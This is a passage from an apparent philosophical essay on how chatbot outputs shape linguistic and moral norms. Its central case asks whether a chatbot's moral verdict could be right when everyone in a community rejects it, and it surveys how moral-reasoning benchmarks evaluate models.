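Some effects on language are already measurable. *Technohybridism* cites an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. It also cites a preprint reporting that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. These figures measure which words people use, and *Technohybridism* acknowledges that they do not yet show a change in meaning. To attribute a change to machines, researchers would have to compare it with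 how the language would have developed without them.

A change in how often people encounter a phrase becomes a change in norms when, for example, they start to treat departures from the new pattern as errors. Suppose chatbots almost always write "You may want to consider telling her" instead of "You ought to tell her." After some years, people might hear "ought" as rude, and teachers might cross it out in essays. The norm would then belong to the people who enforced it. *Technohybridism* denies that the machines' outputs have any normative authority of their own, on the grounds that norms come from how people take up those outputs.

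Chatbots' outputs can influence how people treat later outputs, which makes it harder to hold treatment fixed in an experiment. For example, raters who are used to gentle advice from older chatbots may mark down a new model for saying "ought". This influence also complicates theories on which a chatbot's words get their meaning from the language community. If a chatbot's outputs help change how English speakers use "ought", they indirectly help change what its own "ought" means. That meaning would still depend constitutively on the community, just as a dictionary depends on the usage it describes even if it also influences that usage.

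### Right where everyone is wrong

Suppose everyone in a country accepts that a lender may take a debtor's child as a servant. A lender asks a chatbot how to recover a loan, and it replies, "You ought not to take the child." The lender, the raters and the developers all consider this a mistake. If their verdicts determine what is correct, the chatbot is wrong. But Brandom's reply to the charge of relativism suggests that people's treatment only makes the chatbot's sentence something that can be right or wrong, in which case the chatbot could be right.

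No experiment can fully reproduce the case of the debtor's child, in which nobody in the country has a correct answer to compare with the chatbot's. Researchers could train a model on ratings from people who all believe some popular myth and see whether it repeats the myth, but the researchers themselves would know the correct answer.

Common tests of moral reasoning would count the reply as an error. *Position* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, finds that existing benchmarks mainly check whether models reproduce the distribution of human values. They compare models' answers with people's in surveys and in exercises such as the Moral Machine, where respondents choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The review recommends also testing whether models can identify moral principles and apply them correctly. This would be better, but someone would still have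 to decide which principles were correct.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to avoid relying on human answers. It distinguishes producing acceptable verdicts from producing them for appropriate reasons, and proposes to measure the second through structural conditions. Researchers in the imaginary country could apply this idea by checking whether the chatbot's verdict fits others that everyone accepts, such as that a child need not go to prison for her father's theft. They could also check whether the verdict stays the same when the lender rephrases his question, and whether it changes when the person he wants to take is the borrower himself. Good results would suggest that the reply was not a random error, but they would not show that it was true, because a consistent set of moral views can still be mistaken.

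A stricter definition of moral competence would exclude the chatbot from the start. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accounts of human moral judgment usually include emotion, bodily experience and participation in normative practices. It says that current models lack moral competence in a strong sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. If participating in normative practices also requires recognition from other people, people in the country could deny the chatbot competence by ignoring it. Ignoring it would not make its reply false, since a foreign visitor whom nobody there would listen to could say the same thing to the lender and be right.
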